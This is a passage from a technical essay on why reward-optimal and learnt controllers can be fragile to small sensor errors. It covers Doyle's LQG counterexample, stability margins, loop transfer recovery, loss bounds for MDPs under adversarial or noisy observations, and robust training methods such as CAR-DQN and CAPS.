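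For a controller that reads both states exactly, the LQR is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q). At q = 1, f is 4.24, and the loop is stable as long as the overall gain stays above 0.47 times its design value. If only the reading of x₂ is scaled by a factor c, stability requires 1 + f(1 − c) > 0, so c must stay below 1 + 1/f. At q = 1, a reading of x₂ that is 24% too high destabilises the loop, although the loop would stay stable if both readings were ten times too high. At q = 1,000,000, a reading of x₂ that is only 0.1% too high destabilises it. The LQR guarantee therefore doesn't protect against one miscalibrated sensor among several, even when the whole state is measured.

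In Doyle's problem, the controller receives only y, and a Kalman filter estimates both states. The filter's gain for each state is d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Let m be the factor by which the motor responds too strongly or, equivalently, the sensor reads too high. The plant and the filter together have four states, and stability depends on the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial. Its last two coefficients are

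d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

1 + (1 − m)df

The loop can be stable only if both are positive, so m must be below 1 + 1/(df) and above 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df). With q = σ = 1, the upper limit is 1.056. As q and σ increase, so do f and d, and both limits approach 1. With q = σ = 1,000,000, a rise in gain of about one part in a million destabilises the loop. Since f and d are always above 4, a 6.25% increase in gain always destabilises the loop, however small q and σ are.

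A large q means tight control with little concern for the size of the actions, and a large σ means a sensor that is precise compared with the disturbances. These assumptions can be dangerous, though neither looks it, because the filter has no way to represent a sensor that reads slightly high. It predicts each reading from the actions taken so far and attributes any discrepancy to a disturbance or sensor noise. With large gains, the controller acts forcefully on this mistaken attribution. At m = 1 + 1/(df), the loop can hold a constant deviation with no disturbance present, and above that value the deviation grows.

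In the Honeywell report *Optimal Linear Control* (1979), Harvey, Safonov, Doyle and colleagues concluded that optimal controllers with state estimators have no guaranteed stability margins. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) makes clear that any given LQG loop tolerates some mismatch between plant and model, but that no single amount of mismatch is safe for all such loops.

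### The same weakness in a learnt controller

Venkataraman and Seiler used Doyle's example to test whether reinforcement learning produces equally fragile controllers. They discretised the plant in steps of 0.1 seconds, with a sensor noise variance of 1, a disturbance variance of 1,000 and q = 1,000. They compared the exact LQG optimum with the result of a policy search over the four parameters of a small controller with memory. The search took 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random starts.

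| Controller | Cost | Gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG optimum | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | ±0.070° |
| Best found by policy search | 148,800 (8.3% higher) | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | ±0.331° |

The optimal controller tolerates a gain increase of only 0.07%, so a sensor that reads 0.1% high destabilises it. Yet it is optimal for the sensor noise included in its design, and its excess loss under that noise is zero. A test with the same noise and a perfectly calibrated sensor would not reveal this weakness. Even with the miscalibrated sensor, a short test could miss the fault, because deviations grow slowly just beyond the limit. For the matrices in the paper, they take roughly 1,000 steps to double.

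The learnt controller tolerates an increase about 16 times as large, but still only 1.1%. Its higher cost came with some extra margin by accident, since the search did not reward stability under a changed gain. The experiment also idealises learning. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the cost and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs, and they searched over four parameters, far fewer than a neural network has. The experiment therefore shows that the fragility comes from the objective and can arise without a lack of data or a crude algorithm.

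A better sensor can also make a controller harder to learn from limited data. Lee and colleagues derive a lower bound on the excess cost of any algorithm that turns recorded data into a linear controller. In a discrete-time system similar to Doyle's example, with the sensor noise and the action penalty both set to σ, the bound is proportional to 1/(Nσ^1.5) once the number of recorded runs, N, is large enough. Reducing σ by a factor of 100 therefore takes 1,000 times as many runs to reach the same bound, although the cost of the best controller barely changes.

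Venkataraman and Seiler's second plant was a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow motion of the whole body and a lightly damped vibration ten times as fast. They measured each controller's tolerance by its disk margin, which allows gain and timing to change together. A controller with a disk margin of 1.01 tolerates gain changes of about 1% in either direction. The LQG optimum had a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of 1.0091. In 25 runs, policy search produced controllers with costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, at most 18% above the optimum, and disk margins between 1.0131 and 1.31. Some of these controllers were nearly as fragile as the optimum while others tolerated gain changes of more than 20%, so a near-optimal cost did not guarantee a useful margin.

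Training with stronger disturbances makes the margins smaller in Doyle's example, as the formula for d predicts. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the controller's action by 1 + δ during training, with δ drawn at random between −b and b. This puts the error inside the loop, where a scale error in the sensor would also act. They tried b = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with 20 training runs at each level for Doyle's example. In both Doyle's example and the flexible aircraft, increasing b raised the disk margin but worsened performance. A designer can therefore choose b to trade performance for margin without a model of the plant. However, the evidence is numerical, and they leave the theory to later work. The method also trains for an error the designer anticipated, and perturbing the action doesn't imitate a fault in just one of several sensors.

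### Recovering the margins

In Doyle's example, a single disturbance pushes both states equally, which is unusual. If it entered only at x₂, where the action enters, the optimal LQG loop with q = 1 and a disturbance intensity of 1,000,000 would be stable for gain factors from 0.52 to 6.05. With the disturbance in both states, the upper limit is 1.0002. The unusual disturbance isn't the whole explanation, though, because at an intensity of 1 the loop is stable only for factors from 0.91 to 1.08 even when the disturbance enters only at x₂.

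*Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) turned this dependence into a design method, now known as loop transfer recovery. The designer builds the filter as if extra disturbances entered together with the action. As the assumed intensity of these disturbances increases, the loop's response and margins at the plant input approach those of the LQR with exact readings. Full recovery is generally not possible if the plant initially responds in the wrong direction, as some aircraft do when they dip before climbing.

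Harvey and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability margins and the accuracy of the state estimate. For Doyle's plant with q = σ = 1, one can calculate both. The costs below are for the real noise, with a correctly calibrated sensor.

| Intensity of the fictitious disturbance | Gain factors that keep the loop stable | Cost relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LQG optimum) | 0.92 to 1.06 | 1 |
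| 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 to 2.45 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.05 | about 600 |

A filter designed for huge disturbances follows the sensor closely and passes much of its noise on to the motor. The designer gains tolerance of a miscalibrated sensor but loses performance under ordinary random noise. A moderate setting may still be worthwhile, because a loop that survives a 35% scale error at 2.5 times the cost is more useful than one that fails at 6%. However, Ursu and Toader argue that a loop designed with recovery can also lose its robustness.

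Lee and colleagues call their own version of the problem contrived, but they point to similar sensitivity in systems that respond strongly to some combinations of actions and weakly to others. They also give a variant whose plant is stable without control, so the fragility doesn't depend on an unstable plant. The problem also arises in practice, in the control of mirror alignment in LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026), every LQG controller that outperformed the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin, while the hand-tuned controller met the stability requirements. The paper addressed this by adding an explicit limit on fragility to the LQG problem.

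Doyle concluded from his counterexample that designers who use LQG have to test the margins of each design, as engineers using older methods already did. With a linear model, this means scaling the gain of one channel at a time, including the sensor channels, and calculating where the loop becomes unstable. There may be no such model for a learnt controller, but Venkataraman and Seiler note that engineers can estimate margins from data alone.

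## When the reward-optimal policy is also robust

Most systems are neither linear nor scored by a quadratic cost, so no exact formula gives the effect of sensor noise on them. The method behind the linear formulas still works. It adds up the loss from each wrong action, measured by the best controller's value function. In a general MDP, this gives an upper bound on the total loss, provided the policy is optimal at every state. The bound's usefulness depends on how sharply the value changes between states.

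### A bound for smooth values

Let Q* be the action-value function of the best controller. In state s the best action is a*, the one with the highest Q*(s, a). The sensor delivers ŝ instead, and the controller takes â, the action with the highest Q*(ŝ, a). Suppose that ŝ is never more than ε away from s, and that for every action Q* changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous with constant L. Then

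Q*(s, â) ≥ Q*(ŝ, â) − Lε, because ŝ and s are at most ε apart

Q*(ŝ, â) ≥ Q*(ŝ, a*), because â is the best action at ŝ

Q*(ŝ, a*) ≥ Q*(s, a*) − Lε, because ŝ and s are at most ε apart

Together these give Q*(s, â) ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 2Lε, so one misreading lowers the expected return by at most 2Lε if the controller acts optimally from then on.

It won't act perfectly from then on, because later readings are wrong too, so the costs have to be added up. The cost at step t is V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, âₜ), and Q*(sₜ, âₜ) is the expected reward at that step plus γ times the expected V*(sₜ₊₁). Multiply each cost by γᵗ and sum over the run. Every value from V*(s₁) onwards then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is V*(s₀) minus the expected return under noise, which is the total loss:

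total loss = E[Σ γᵗ(V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, âₜ))] ≤ 2Lε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2Lε/(1 − γ)

This sum is over the states the system visits when its readings are noisy, so the policy has to be optimal at every state, including those it would never reach without noise. The bound holds even if someone who knows the true state and the whole history chooses the errors to do as much harm as possible, as long as the errors carry no information about the next random disturbance.

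Suppose, for example, that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so the return is at most 100, and that Q* changes by at most 2 per degree of some angle. Errors of up to 0.01° then reduce the return by at most 4, and errors of up to 0.1° by at most 40. For errors of up to 1°, the bound is 400, which is uninformative because the return can't fall by more than 100. With these rewards and this γ, the bound is informative only if Lε is below 0.5, so a reading error must change Q* by less than half the maximum reward for a single step.

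No one can improve on this bound without further information about the system, because a simple game reaches it. Each round, the controller reads a number s and chooses to receive either s or −s. The next number is 0.1 whatever it chooses. Here L = 1, and a sensor error just above 0.1 can make the reading negative, so the controller takes −0.1 instead of 0.1. It loses 0.2 per round and 20 over the run, which matches the bound of 2Lε/(1 − γ).

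Few systems spend all their time in states where a misreading reduces reward. A misreading loses no reward if the best action at the sensed state ŝ is also the best action at the true state s, so only states within ε of a switch in the best action add to the loss. If a noisy run spends 5% of its discounted time in such states, a bound of 40 on the loss falls to 2.

For which systems is Q* smooth enough? Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, prove one sufficient condition. Suppose that, per unit of distance between states, the reward changes by at most L_r and the next-state probabilities by at most L_P, summed over all next states. If no reward exceeds R in size, their result gives

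L = L_r + γRL_P/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, this is L_r + 99L_P. Li and colleagues have physical systems in mind, but the condition on the probabilities rules out any deterministic system in which nearby states lead to different next states. In such a system, the next-state distributions of two nearby states don't overlap, so they differ by 2 however close the states are, and no finite L_P exists. The condition needs random disturbances that make these distributions overlap.

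A simpler argument covers deterministic systems. If two runs start from nearby states and take the same actions, and the distance between them grows by at most a factor K per step, then their rewards at each step differ by at most L_r times that distance. Summing the discounted differences gives L = L_r/(1 − γK). With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, L is 100L_r. With K = 1.02, the sum no longer converges. Feedback may still keep Q* smooth in such a system, but this argument can't prove it.

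### A path beside a cliff

The bound fails where the value drops suddenly. For example, a robot might follow a path with a cliff to its left. It is x centimetres from the edge and can shift sideways by any distance. It earns 1 − 0.001x per step because the ground is slightly better near the edge, and the run ends if x falls below zero. With exact sensor readings and γ = 0.99, the best policy moves to x = 0 and stays there, for a return of 100.

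If the sensor reads x + e, the robot shifts by −(x + e) and arrives at −e, so every positive error sends it over the edge. If positive and negative errors are equally likely, a run that starts at the edge has a return of about 2, whether the errors are a millimetre or a thousandth of a millimetre. Q* drops by about 99 at the shift that just carries the robot over the edge, so L is infinite.

A controller designed for errors of up to 1 cm would aim for x = 1 and land between 0 and 2. It would lose at most 0.2 of the 100, so almost all of the reward-optimal policy's loss is excess loss. Following the edge gains very little and is the right choice only if the readings are exact.

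Random disturbances make the problem milder. Suppose the robot also slips sideways at each step by a uniformly random distance of up to 5 cm in either direction. The best policy with exact readings now aims for x = 5 and returns about 99.5. While the robot is on the path, Q* changes by at most about 9.9 per centimetre, so the bound applies again, and errors of up to 0.01 cm reduce the return by at most about 20. In the worst case, the robot always aims 0.01 cm too close to the edge, which gives it a 0.1% chance of falling at each step and reduces its return by about 9. But the policy keeps only enough distance from the edge to allow for the slips, not for larger sensor errors. If every reading is wrong by 1 cm in the harmful direction, the robot has a 10% chance of falling at each step and its return drops to about 9.

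### An adversary that chooses the readings

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same danger with a car that hits a wall because its GPS position is slightly off. Its general model, the state-adversarial MDP, adds an adversary ν to an ordinary MDP. The adversary gives the controller a reading ν(s) from a permitted set B(s) instead of the true state s. It represents the worst sensor error that B(s) allows, and it always gives the same reading in the same state.

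For a fixed policy π, the value under the worst readings satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σₐ π(a | ŝ) E[R + γṼ(s′)]

This resembles Bellman's equation, with a minimum over readings in place of the maximum over actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, in which the actions are the possible readings and the reward is the negative of the controller's reward. When the system has few enough states, standard methods can therefore compute how badly a given policy may do. Finding a policy that does well against its own worst adversary is much harder.

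An example with three states, S1, S2 and S3, shows why. The controller can stay where it is or move on, from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 to S1. It earns 1 for moving on from S1 and 1 for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may report any state as any other. (The transition list printed in the paper's appendix contradicts its text, and this description follows the text.)

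| Policy | Return without noise, from S1, S2, S3 | Return under the worst readings |
|---|---|---|
| Move on in S1, stay in S2 and S3 (optimal) | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Choose at random, half and half | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

The adversary defeats the optimal policy by reporting S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when the true state is S2 or S3. The policy then takes the wrong action at every step. A single mistake does little harm, because the best return after it is still 99, but a mistake at every step reduces the return to zero. A policy that chooses actions at random ignores the readings, so the adversary can't influence it.

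Zhang and colleagues draw two theorems from this example. The first is that the best response to an adversary may have to be random. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that does at least as well as any random one from every state. In this example, none of the eight deterministic policies does as well as random choice from all three states. Six of them stay at some readings and move on at others, and the adversary can keep the return of each of those six at zero.

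The second theorem is that there may be no policy that is best from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, because always staying does. It would then have to stay at every reading, including S1, because the adversary can report S1 in any state. But always staying earns nothing from S1, where choosing at random earns 50.

This theorem concerns policies that are best from every starting state at once. With finitely many states and a fixed starting distribution, a best memoryless policy does exist, because each policy then has a single worst-case return, which varies continuously with the policy's probabilities. For example, if the three starting states are equally likely, always staying averages 66.7 and choosing at random averages 50.

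Both theorems also assume that the controller has no memory. Zhang and colleagues suggest policies that use the history as a topic for further work. In their example, such a policy does much better if the controller also receives its rewards. It can stay once, then keep staying if the reward is 1. If the reward is 0, the controller must be in S1, so it moves on and then stays. This earns at least 99 from any starting state without using the readings.

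The example proves that a policy can be optimal at every state and still lose all its reward because of bad readings. It doesn't show much about small errors, because this sensor may report anything. The 2Lε bound also applies here. If all states are a distance of 1 from each other, then L = 1 and ε = 1, and the bound is 200, twice the true loss.

### How far the action probabilities may shift

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss that doesn't require smooth values or an optimal policy. It depends on how much a wrong reading can change the controller's action probabilities. They measure the change by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. With two actions, it is the amount of probability that shifts from one action to the other. The theorem states that the loss is at most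 this distance, in the worst case over all states and permitted readings, times

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (the size of the largest reward)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of magnitude at most 1, α is about 19,800. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 200 in discounted return, so the theorem's bound is informative only if the action probabilities shift by less than about 1%. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shift must be less than about 0.5%.

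The proof leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term. Restoring it makes α equal to 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward, or 20,000, which makes no practical difference. Some systems do lose this much. Suppose the right action earns 1 per step, but a single wrong action earns −1 at that step and every later one. If noise causes the wrong action with a small probability p at each step, the loss is close to 20,000p. In the three-state example, where a mistake loses only 1, the same error probability gives a loss of at most 100p. The theorem doesn't assume that the system can recover from a mistake, so its bound must also hold for systems that can't.

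For a policy that always picks a single action in each state, the total variation distance is either 0 or 1. The theorem therefore proves that there is no loss if the action never changes, and otherwise gives no useful bound. The 2Lε bound is more informative for such policies because it allows the action to change when both actions are nearly equally good. Zhang and colleagues use their theorem mainly to justify training methods that penalise shifts in the action probabilities.

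### Policies that lose nothing

Jarne Ornia and colleagues study random noise instead of an adversary, and ask which policies lose nothing at all. They call the result of averaging a policy over the possible readings the disturbed policy, and describe four sets of policies:

- Constant policies have the same action probabilities at every reading.
- Fixed points have action probabilities that this averaging leaves unchanged in every state. The optimal policy in the three-state example is a fixed point if the sensor confuses only S2 with S3, because it stays in both.
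- Policies with zero noise disadvantage may act differently under noise, but the actions they take instead are just as good on average. Formally, V(x) equals the average of Q(x, u) over the disturbed policy's actions u, in every state x.
- Maximally robust policies have no loss of return from the given starting states. Such a policy may still act badly under noise in states that no run ever reaches.

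Each set contains the one before it, by the inclusion theorem. Jarne Ornia and colleagues add that, for most systems, each set is strictly larger than the one before.

If a policy is optimal at every state, no term in the sum of losses derived earlier can be negative, because no action is better than the best one. The total loss is therefore zero only if every term is zero. This means the policy is perfectly robust to a given noise exactly when the noise leads only to optimal actions in every state that the noisy runs reach.

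Whether the reward-optimal policy is also robust depends on the reward as well as the sensor. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that for any noise, and any system that keeps returning to every state under every policy, some reward makes every policy maximally robust. A constant reward is one example. There is also a reward that makes only the fixed points maximally robust.

A policy can be perfectly robust in this sense and still perform badly, like the cart controller that always pushes left. Even the worst policy in the three-state example is maximally robust. It stays in S1 and moves on from S2 and S3, so it earns nothing with exact readings, and noise can only increase its return. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore look for the most robust policy among those with nearly the highest noise-free return.

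*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) fixes the policy and an acceptable loss, then looks for the largest deviation from the assumed sensor model that keeps the loss within that limit. This deviation is easy to calculate in the three-state example. If the adversary can falsify each reading only with probability δ, the optimal policy makes a mistake on a fraction δ of its steps. Each mistake reduces the reward by 1, so the loss is 100δ. A designer who can accept a loss of 10 can therefore tolerate false readings 10% of the time.

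### The claim that the optimal policy is the most robust one

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reach a far more optimistic conclusion than Zhang and colleagues. They argue that a best policy against the worst sensor readings does exist, and that it is the reward-optimal policy. If so, a controller could be made robust without losing any performance when there is no noise.

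The result depends on the consistency assumption, under which all readings within ε of a state have the same optimal actions as that state. The optimal policy then takes an action that is optimal in the true state whatever the adversary reports, so its return is as high as without noise, which is the most any policy can achieve. The three-state example doesn't contradict this result, because its adversary may report states whose optimal actions differ from those of the true state, which violates the assumption.

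If the state space is connected, so that one can pass from any state to any other through the states in between, the theorem covers only problems that a constant policy can solve. Any two states can then be joined by a chain of steps no longer than ε. Under the theorem's assumption, each state in the chain has the same optimal actions as the one before, so the first and last states have the same optimal actions too. Since this is true of any two states, a single action must be optimal everywhere. For the pole, with ε = 0.01°, a chain of 2,000 steps joins a lean of 10° to the left to one of 10° to the right. If the assumption held at each step, the same push would be right at both ends.

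Li and colleagues accept that there are exceptions but argue that they are rare. They prove that every exceptional state lies within ε of a state where the best action is not unique, or of a point where Q* jumps and the best action changes. They estimate that in complicated tasks these states take up a volume of around ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions of the state space. In a connected space, however, the states where the best action changes have to form a wall between the regions that need different actions, and the states within ε of a wall take up a volume proportional to ε. The ε^d estimate would be right if the best action changed only at isolated points. With the cart's four numbers scaled to run from 0 to 1, a flat wall across the middle and ε = 0.01, the exceptional states make up 2% of the space, whereas the ε^d estimate gives about one part in a hundred million.

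The system can often be near the wall even if that region has a small volume. For example, a controller that balances a pole with pushes of fixed strength has to keep switching between left and right, so it spends much of its time there. If Q* is continuous, the two actions are almost equally good close to the wall, and a wrong choice lowers the value by at most 2Lε. At a cliff edge, a single mistake can end the run, even if the exceptional states are just as rare.

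The assumption is much more plausible when the readings are images and the possible images are far apart. Li and colleagues test their method on Atari games with ε = 1/255, which lets the adversary change every pixel by one brightness level. Moving the ball in Pong by one pixel usually changes a few pixels by many levels. Screens that need different actions therefore tend to be much more than ε apart, and the states don't form a connected space. The altered image still shows the same situation, so the best action doesn't change.

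This supports the assumption but makes the theorem less informative about any particular controller. The altered images never occur in the game, so a policy can be optimal on every real screen and do anything on the altered ones. Li and colleagues give the example of a trained network that changes its action when the screen is slightly altered, even though the best action stays the same. They attribute such failures to errors in the network's approximation of Q*.

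In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues replace the consistency assumption with a restriction on the adversary, which can only choose readings that have the same optimal actions as the true state. This makes the optimal policy the most robust one almost by definition, so the result's significance depends entirely on the claim that the restriction excludes very little. That claim again relies on the ε^d estimate.

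The 2025 paper also extends the training method to continuous actions, such as a motor torque that can take any value, but its theorems still assume a finite number of actions. In the boat example, the best action is −x, so it differs at every position, and any error, however small, leads to a suboptimal action. Every state on the line is therefore exceptional, even though Q* has no jumps and the best action is always unique. In the paper's tests on simulated robots with continuous actions, a controller trained with the new method kept 4,860 of its 5,053 points under the worst of six attacks in one task, but only 1,652 of 3,711 in another. These controllers were trained networks, not exact optima, so the results don't settle the theoretical question.

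A policy with continuous actions can't be expected to be exactly consistent, but small errors can also carry only a small penalty. For the boat, the added penalty grows with the square of the error.

The optimal gain can even be the best choice against an adversary when consistency fails everywhere. Suppose the adversary may add any error of up to ε to the boat's reading. It can always choose a constant error, which holds the boat at an average distance of ε from the target whatever the gain k. In units of σw², and with ε in units of σw, the cost is then at least

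ε² + 1/(k(2 − k))

This is lowest at k = 1, the reward-optimal gain. At that gain, the boat's next position depends only on the latest error and the current, so no errors can push the cost above 1 + ε². The reward-optimal gain is therefore the boat's best fixed gain against worst-case errors of any permitted size, but a lower gain was much better against large independent random errors.

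## Why a high score leaves the response to noisy readings open

The bounds so far apply to policies that are optimal at every state. Training produces a network with a high average return from the usual starting states, which is a weaker condition. Such a network can respond badly to noise even where an exactly optimal policy would not.

### Equal scores, different responses

Suppose a robot has to stay near the middle of a beam. Its position is a whole number of centimetres from the middle, each run starts at 0, and at each step the robot can stay where it is or move 1 cm in either direction. It earns a reward of 1 per step, and the run ends when it is more than 3 cm from the middle. Two policies both stay put at a reading of 0. At any other reading, one moves towards the middle and the other moves away from it. With exact readings, the reading is always 0 under either policy, so both earn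 the maximum discounted return of 100 (with γ = 0.99).

Suppose 10% of the readings are wrong by 1 cm, half in each direction. The first policy never strays more than 1 cm and still earns 100, while the second earns about 12.

In practice, training would probably separate these two policies. Learning algorithms try random actions, which would sometimes push the robot off the middle, and there the second policy loses reward. But exploration changes where the robot is, not what the sensors report about a given position. Give the boat from the linear examples two position sensors that always agree in the simulator, and a controller that weights them by β and 1 − β:

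u = −(βy₁ + (1 − β)y₂)

With exact readings, every β gives the best action in every state, and exploration never makes the two readings differ. If the real sensors have independent errors, these add (β² + (1 − β)²)σv² to the cost. With σv = σw, the cost rises from 1 to 1.5 for β = ½, to 2 for β = 1 and to 42 for β = 5. The smoothness bound from the last section doesn't cover this case, because no state produces two different exact readings.

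The reward doesn't determine β. Plain gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step because their inputs are identical, so it preserves their initial difference. Weights that both start at 0 end at ½ each, while weights that start at 0.7 and −0.3 end at 1 and 0. The controller's response to noise therefore depends on its random initial weights.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe the general form of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on new data like the data they were trained on. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage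 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little indication of which copies would do better on corrupted images.

The spread is large compared with the differences in ordinary accuracy, but small compared with the average drop of 56 points, which all the copies shared. Different seeds therefore explain only a minor part of the damage. But in a simplified mathematical model of a neural network, D'Amour and colleagues show that a small constant offset in the inputs, chosen to harm one model, can triple its error while hardly affecting another model with the same score. A biased sensor could likewise harm one of two equally good controllers much more than the other.

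These experiments concern prediction, where a mistake doesn't affect the next input. A controller's mistakes do affect what it reads next, and feedback may correct them or make them worse. Still, the paper's distinction between underspecification and a structural conflict applies to controllers. The LQR's high gain is a structural conflict because a lower gain is better under heavy noise but worse with exact readings. Every successful training run on exact readings therefore ends up with the same fault. The choice of β is underspecified, and setting it to ½ reduces the harm from noise without lowering the noise-free return.

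### Average error and largest error

A network that learns Q will also be slightly wrong about the states it does visit. Suppose its estimate is within δ of Q* for every state and action. Repeating the argument behind the smoothness bound, with an extra δ for each of the two values the network compares, gives

highest noise-free return − return under noise ≤ 2(Lε + δ)/(1 − γ)

In the earlier example with L = 2 per degree and errors of up to 0.01°, the bound rises from 4 for the exact optimum to 24 for δ = 0.1 and 104 for δ = 0.5, which is more than the maximum return of 100. For the bound to be useful, the network's values would have to be accurate to within half a percent of their range at every state.

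Training usually reduces an average error, which can be tiny while the largest error is huge. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the network chooses the right action except in 50 intervals, spaced 0.02 apart and each a millionth wide. It is wrong in only 0.005% of states, so its noise-free return may be almost perfect. But every state is within 0.01 of one of these intervals, so anyone who can shift the reading by up to 0.01 can cause a mistake at every step. Random errors would land in one only about once in 20,000 readings.

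Li and colleagues (2024) construct a decision problem and prove that, for any δ above zero, some estimate of Q has an average error of at most δ and leads to a wrong action in only a small share of states, proportional to δ. With that estimate, every state still has a damaging reading within ε. If the largest error is small, rather than just the average, only states close to the point where the best action changes are vulnerable in their problem.

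The theorem is an existence result, so it shows that a small average error permits this vulnerability, not that training will produce it. A network that changes gradually can't reproduce the one-dimensional example, where the estimate has to rise and fall within a millionth of a unit. This is less reassuring for images, because an 84 × 84 image has 7,056 dimensions, and a region of wrong values can be fairly wide in each and still take up a negligible share of the space.

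Q* is unknown during training, so algorithms cannot measure an estimate's distance from it. They instead reduce the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of Bellman's equation. If that gap is at most η everywhere, the estimate is within η/(1 − γ) of Q*, or 100η when γ = 0.99. A small average gap does not guarantee this. Li and colleagues therefore designed CAR-DQN, a version of the deep Q-network (DQN) that searches the readings within ε of each recorded one for the largest error and gives the most weight to the steps where that error is greatest.

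On four Atari games, they compared it with a network trained on the average error. The attack could again change each pixel by one brightness level, and it used a ten-step search for changes that would make the network choose a different action.

| Game | Average error, no attack | Average error, under attack | CAR-DQN, no attack | CAR-DQN, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
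| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 | 27.0 | 1,356.0 | 1,356.5 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 | 0 | 49,500 | 48,230 |

The two Pong networks score equally well without the attack, but under it one scores 21, the best possible score, and the other −21, the worst. Without the attack, CAR-DQN also kept its score in every game except Freeway, where it lost less than 2%.

The comparison doesn't test robustness to unfamiliar errors, because CAR-DQN's training already searched readings within the attack's range. It also changes both the search around each reading and the extra weight on the worst steps. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues kept the search but weighted all recorded steps equally, and the network still scored 20.7 under attack in Pong, 30.9 in Freeway, 1,316 in BankHeist and 36,760 in RoadRunner. Most of the robustness therefore comes from the search. In the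 2025 paper, Li and colleagues make a parallel argument for policy-gradient methods, using differences in action probabilities instead of errors in Q.

### Why trained policies can be steep

A policy is steep where a small change in the reading changes the action a lot. Sometimes the reward itself favours this, as Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain with a result from optimal control theory. Let the action a lie between −1 and 1 and have a cost c(a), and suppose it affects the system's motion in proportion to its size. Let h be the gain in future return per unit of action. The best action at each moment then maximises

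ha − c(a)

If actions carry no penalty, the quantity to maximise is linear in a, so the best action is 1 when h is positive and −1 when h is negative. The best action jumps between these extremes when the state crosses the point where h changes sign, which engineers call bang-bang control. With a penalty of a², the best action is h/2, limited to the range from −1 to 1, and it changes gradually with the state.

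Many standard test tasks have no action cost. On simulated walking and running tasks, Seyde and colleagues found that networks that could output any action mostly produced the extremes. Policies restricted to the two extremes generally scored about as well.

Bang-bang control need not be fragile, because the two extreme actions are almost equally good near the switching point. Seyde and colleagues tested bang-bang and unrestricted policies with noisy, delayed, stuck and dropped sensor signals and with a lower control frequency, and found that the two performed similarly. They suggest that a robot's inertia smooths out the jumps between extremes. The comparison is weak evidence about the benefits of smoothness, because the unrestricted policies also used mostly extreme actions. A more direct test added penalties for large or abrupt actions during training. Movements became smoother but only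 slightly more robust, and one of the two simulated robots scored lower on the original reward.

Training can also produce a steep policy even when the optimal one is smooth. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained TD3, a widely used algorithm with a deterministic policy, on a task much like the boat in calm water. The best action in this task equals the distance to the goal, but TD3 learnt something close to a switch between two extremes, and its actions oscillated around the goal. They suspect that the network learns to oscillate early in training and then gets stuck in that behaviour.

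Their remedy, CAPS, penalises differences between successive actions and between the actions for nearby states. The first penalty mainly smooths the actions along the path the system takes, while the second also covers readings off that path. According to *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the first had the greater effect on smoothness in the CAPS experiments. On a real drone, Mysore and colleagues compared CAPS with an earlier network whose designers had tried to get smooth control through the reward. CAPS cut the average current from 22.9 to 4.9 amps but raised the average tracking error from 5.2 to 9.3 degrees per second.

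If a policy has Lipschitz constant Λ, an error of ε in the reading changes the action by at most Λε. For a network, the layers give an upper bound on Λ. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches differences by at most the matrix's norm, and then usually applies a function with a slope of at most 1. Two such layers with norms of 3 and 4 therefore change the action by at most 12 times the reading error. The true Λ is often much lower than this bound, because the two layers rarely stretch most in the same direction.

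If the policy is deterministic and its own Q changes by at most G per unit of action, adding up the losses along a run as before gives

total loss ≤ GΛε/(1 − γ)

Unlike the earlier bounds, this one holds even when the policy is far from optimal. With G = 1, Λ = 12, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the total loss is at most 12. A small Λ is not enough, because G depends on what the system does after a wrong action and can be very large or infinite.

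### How small errors grow

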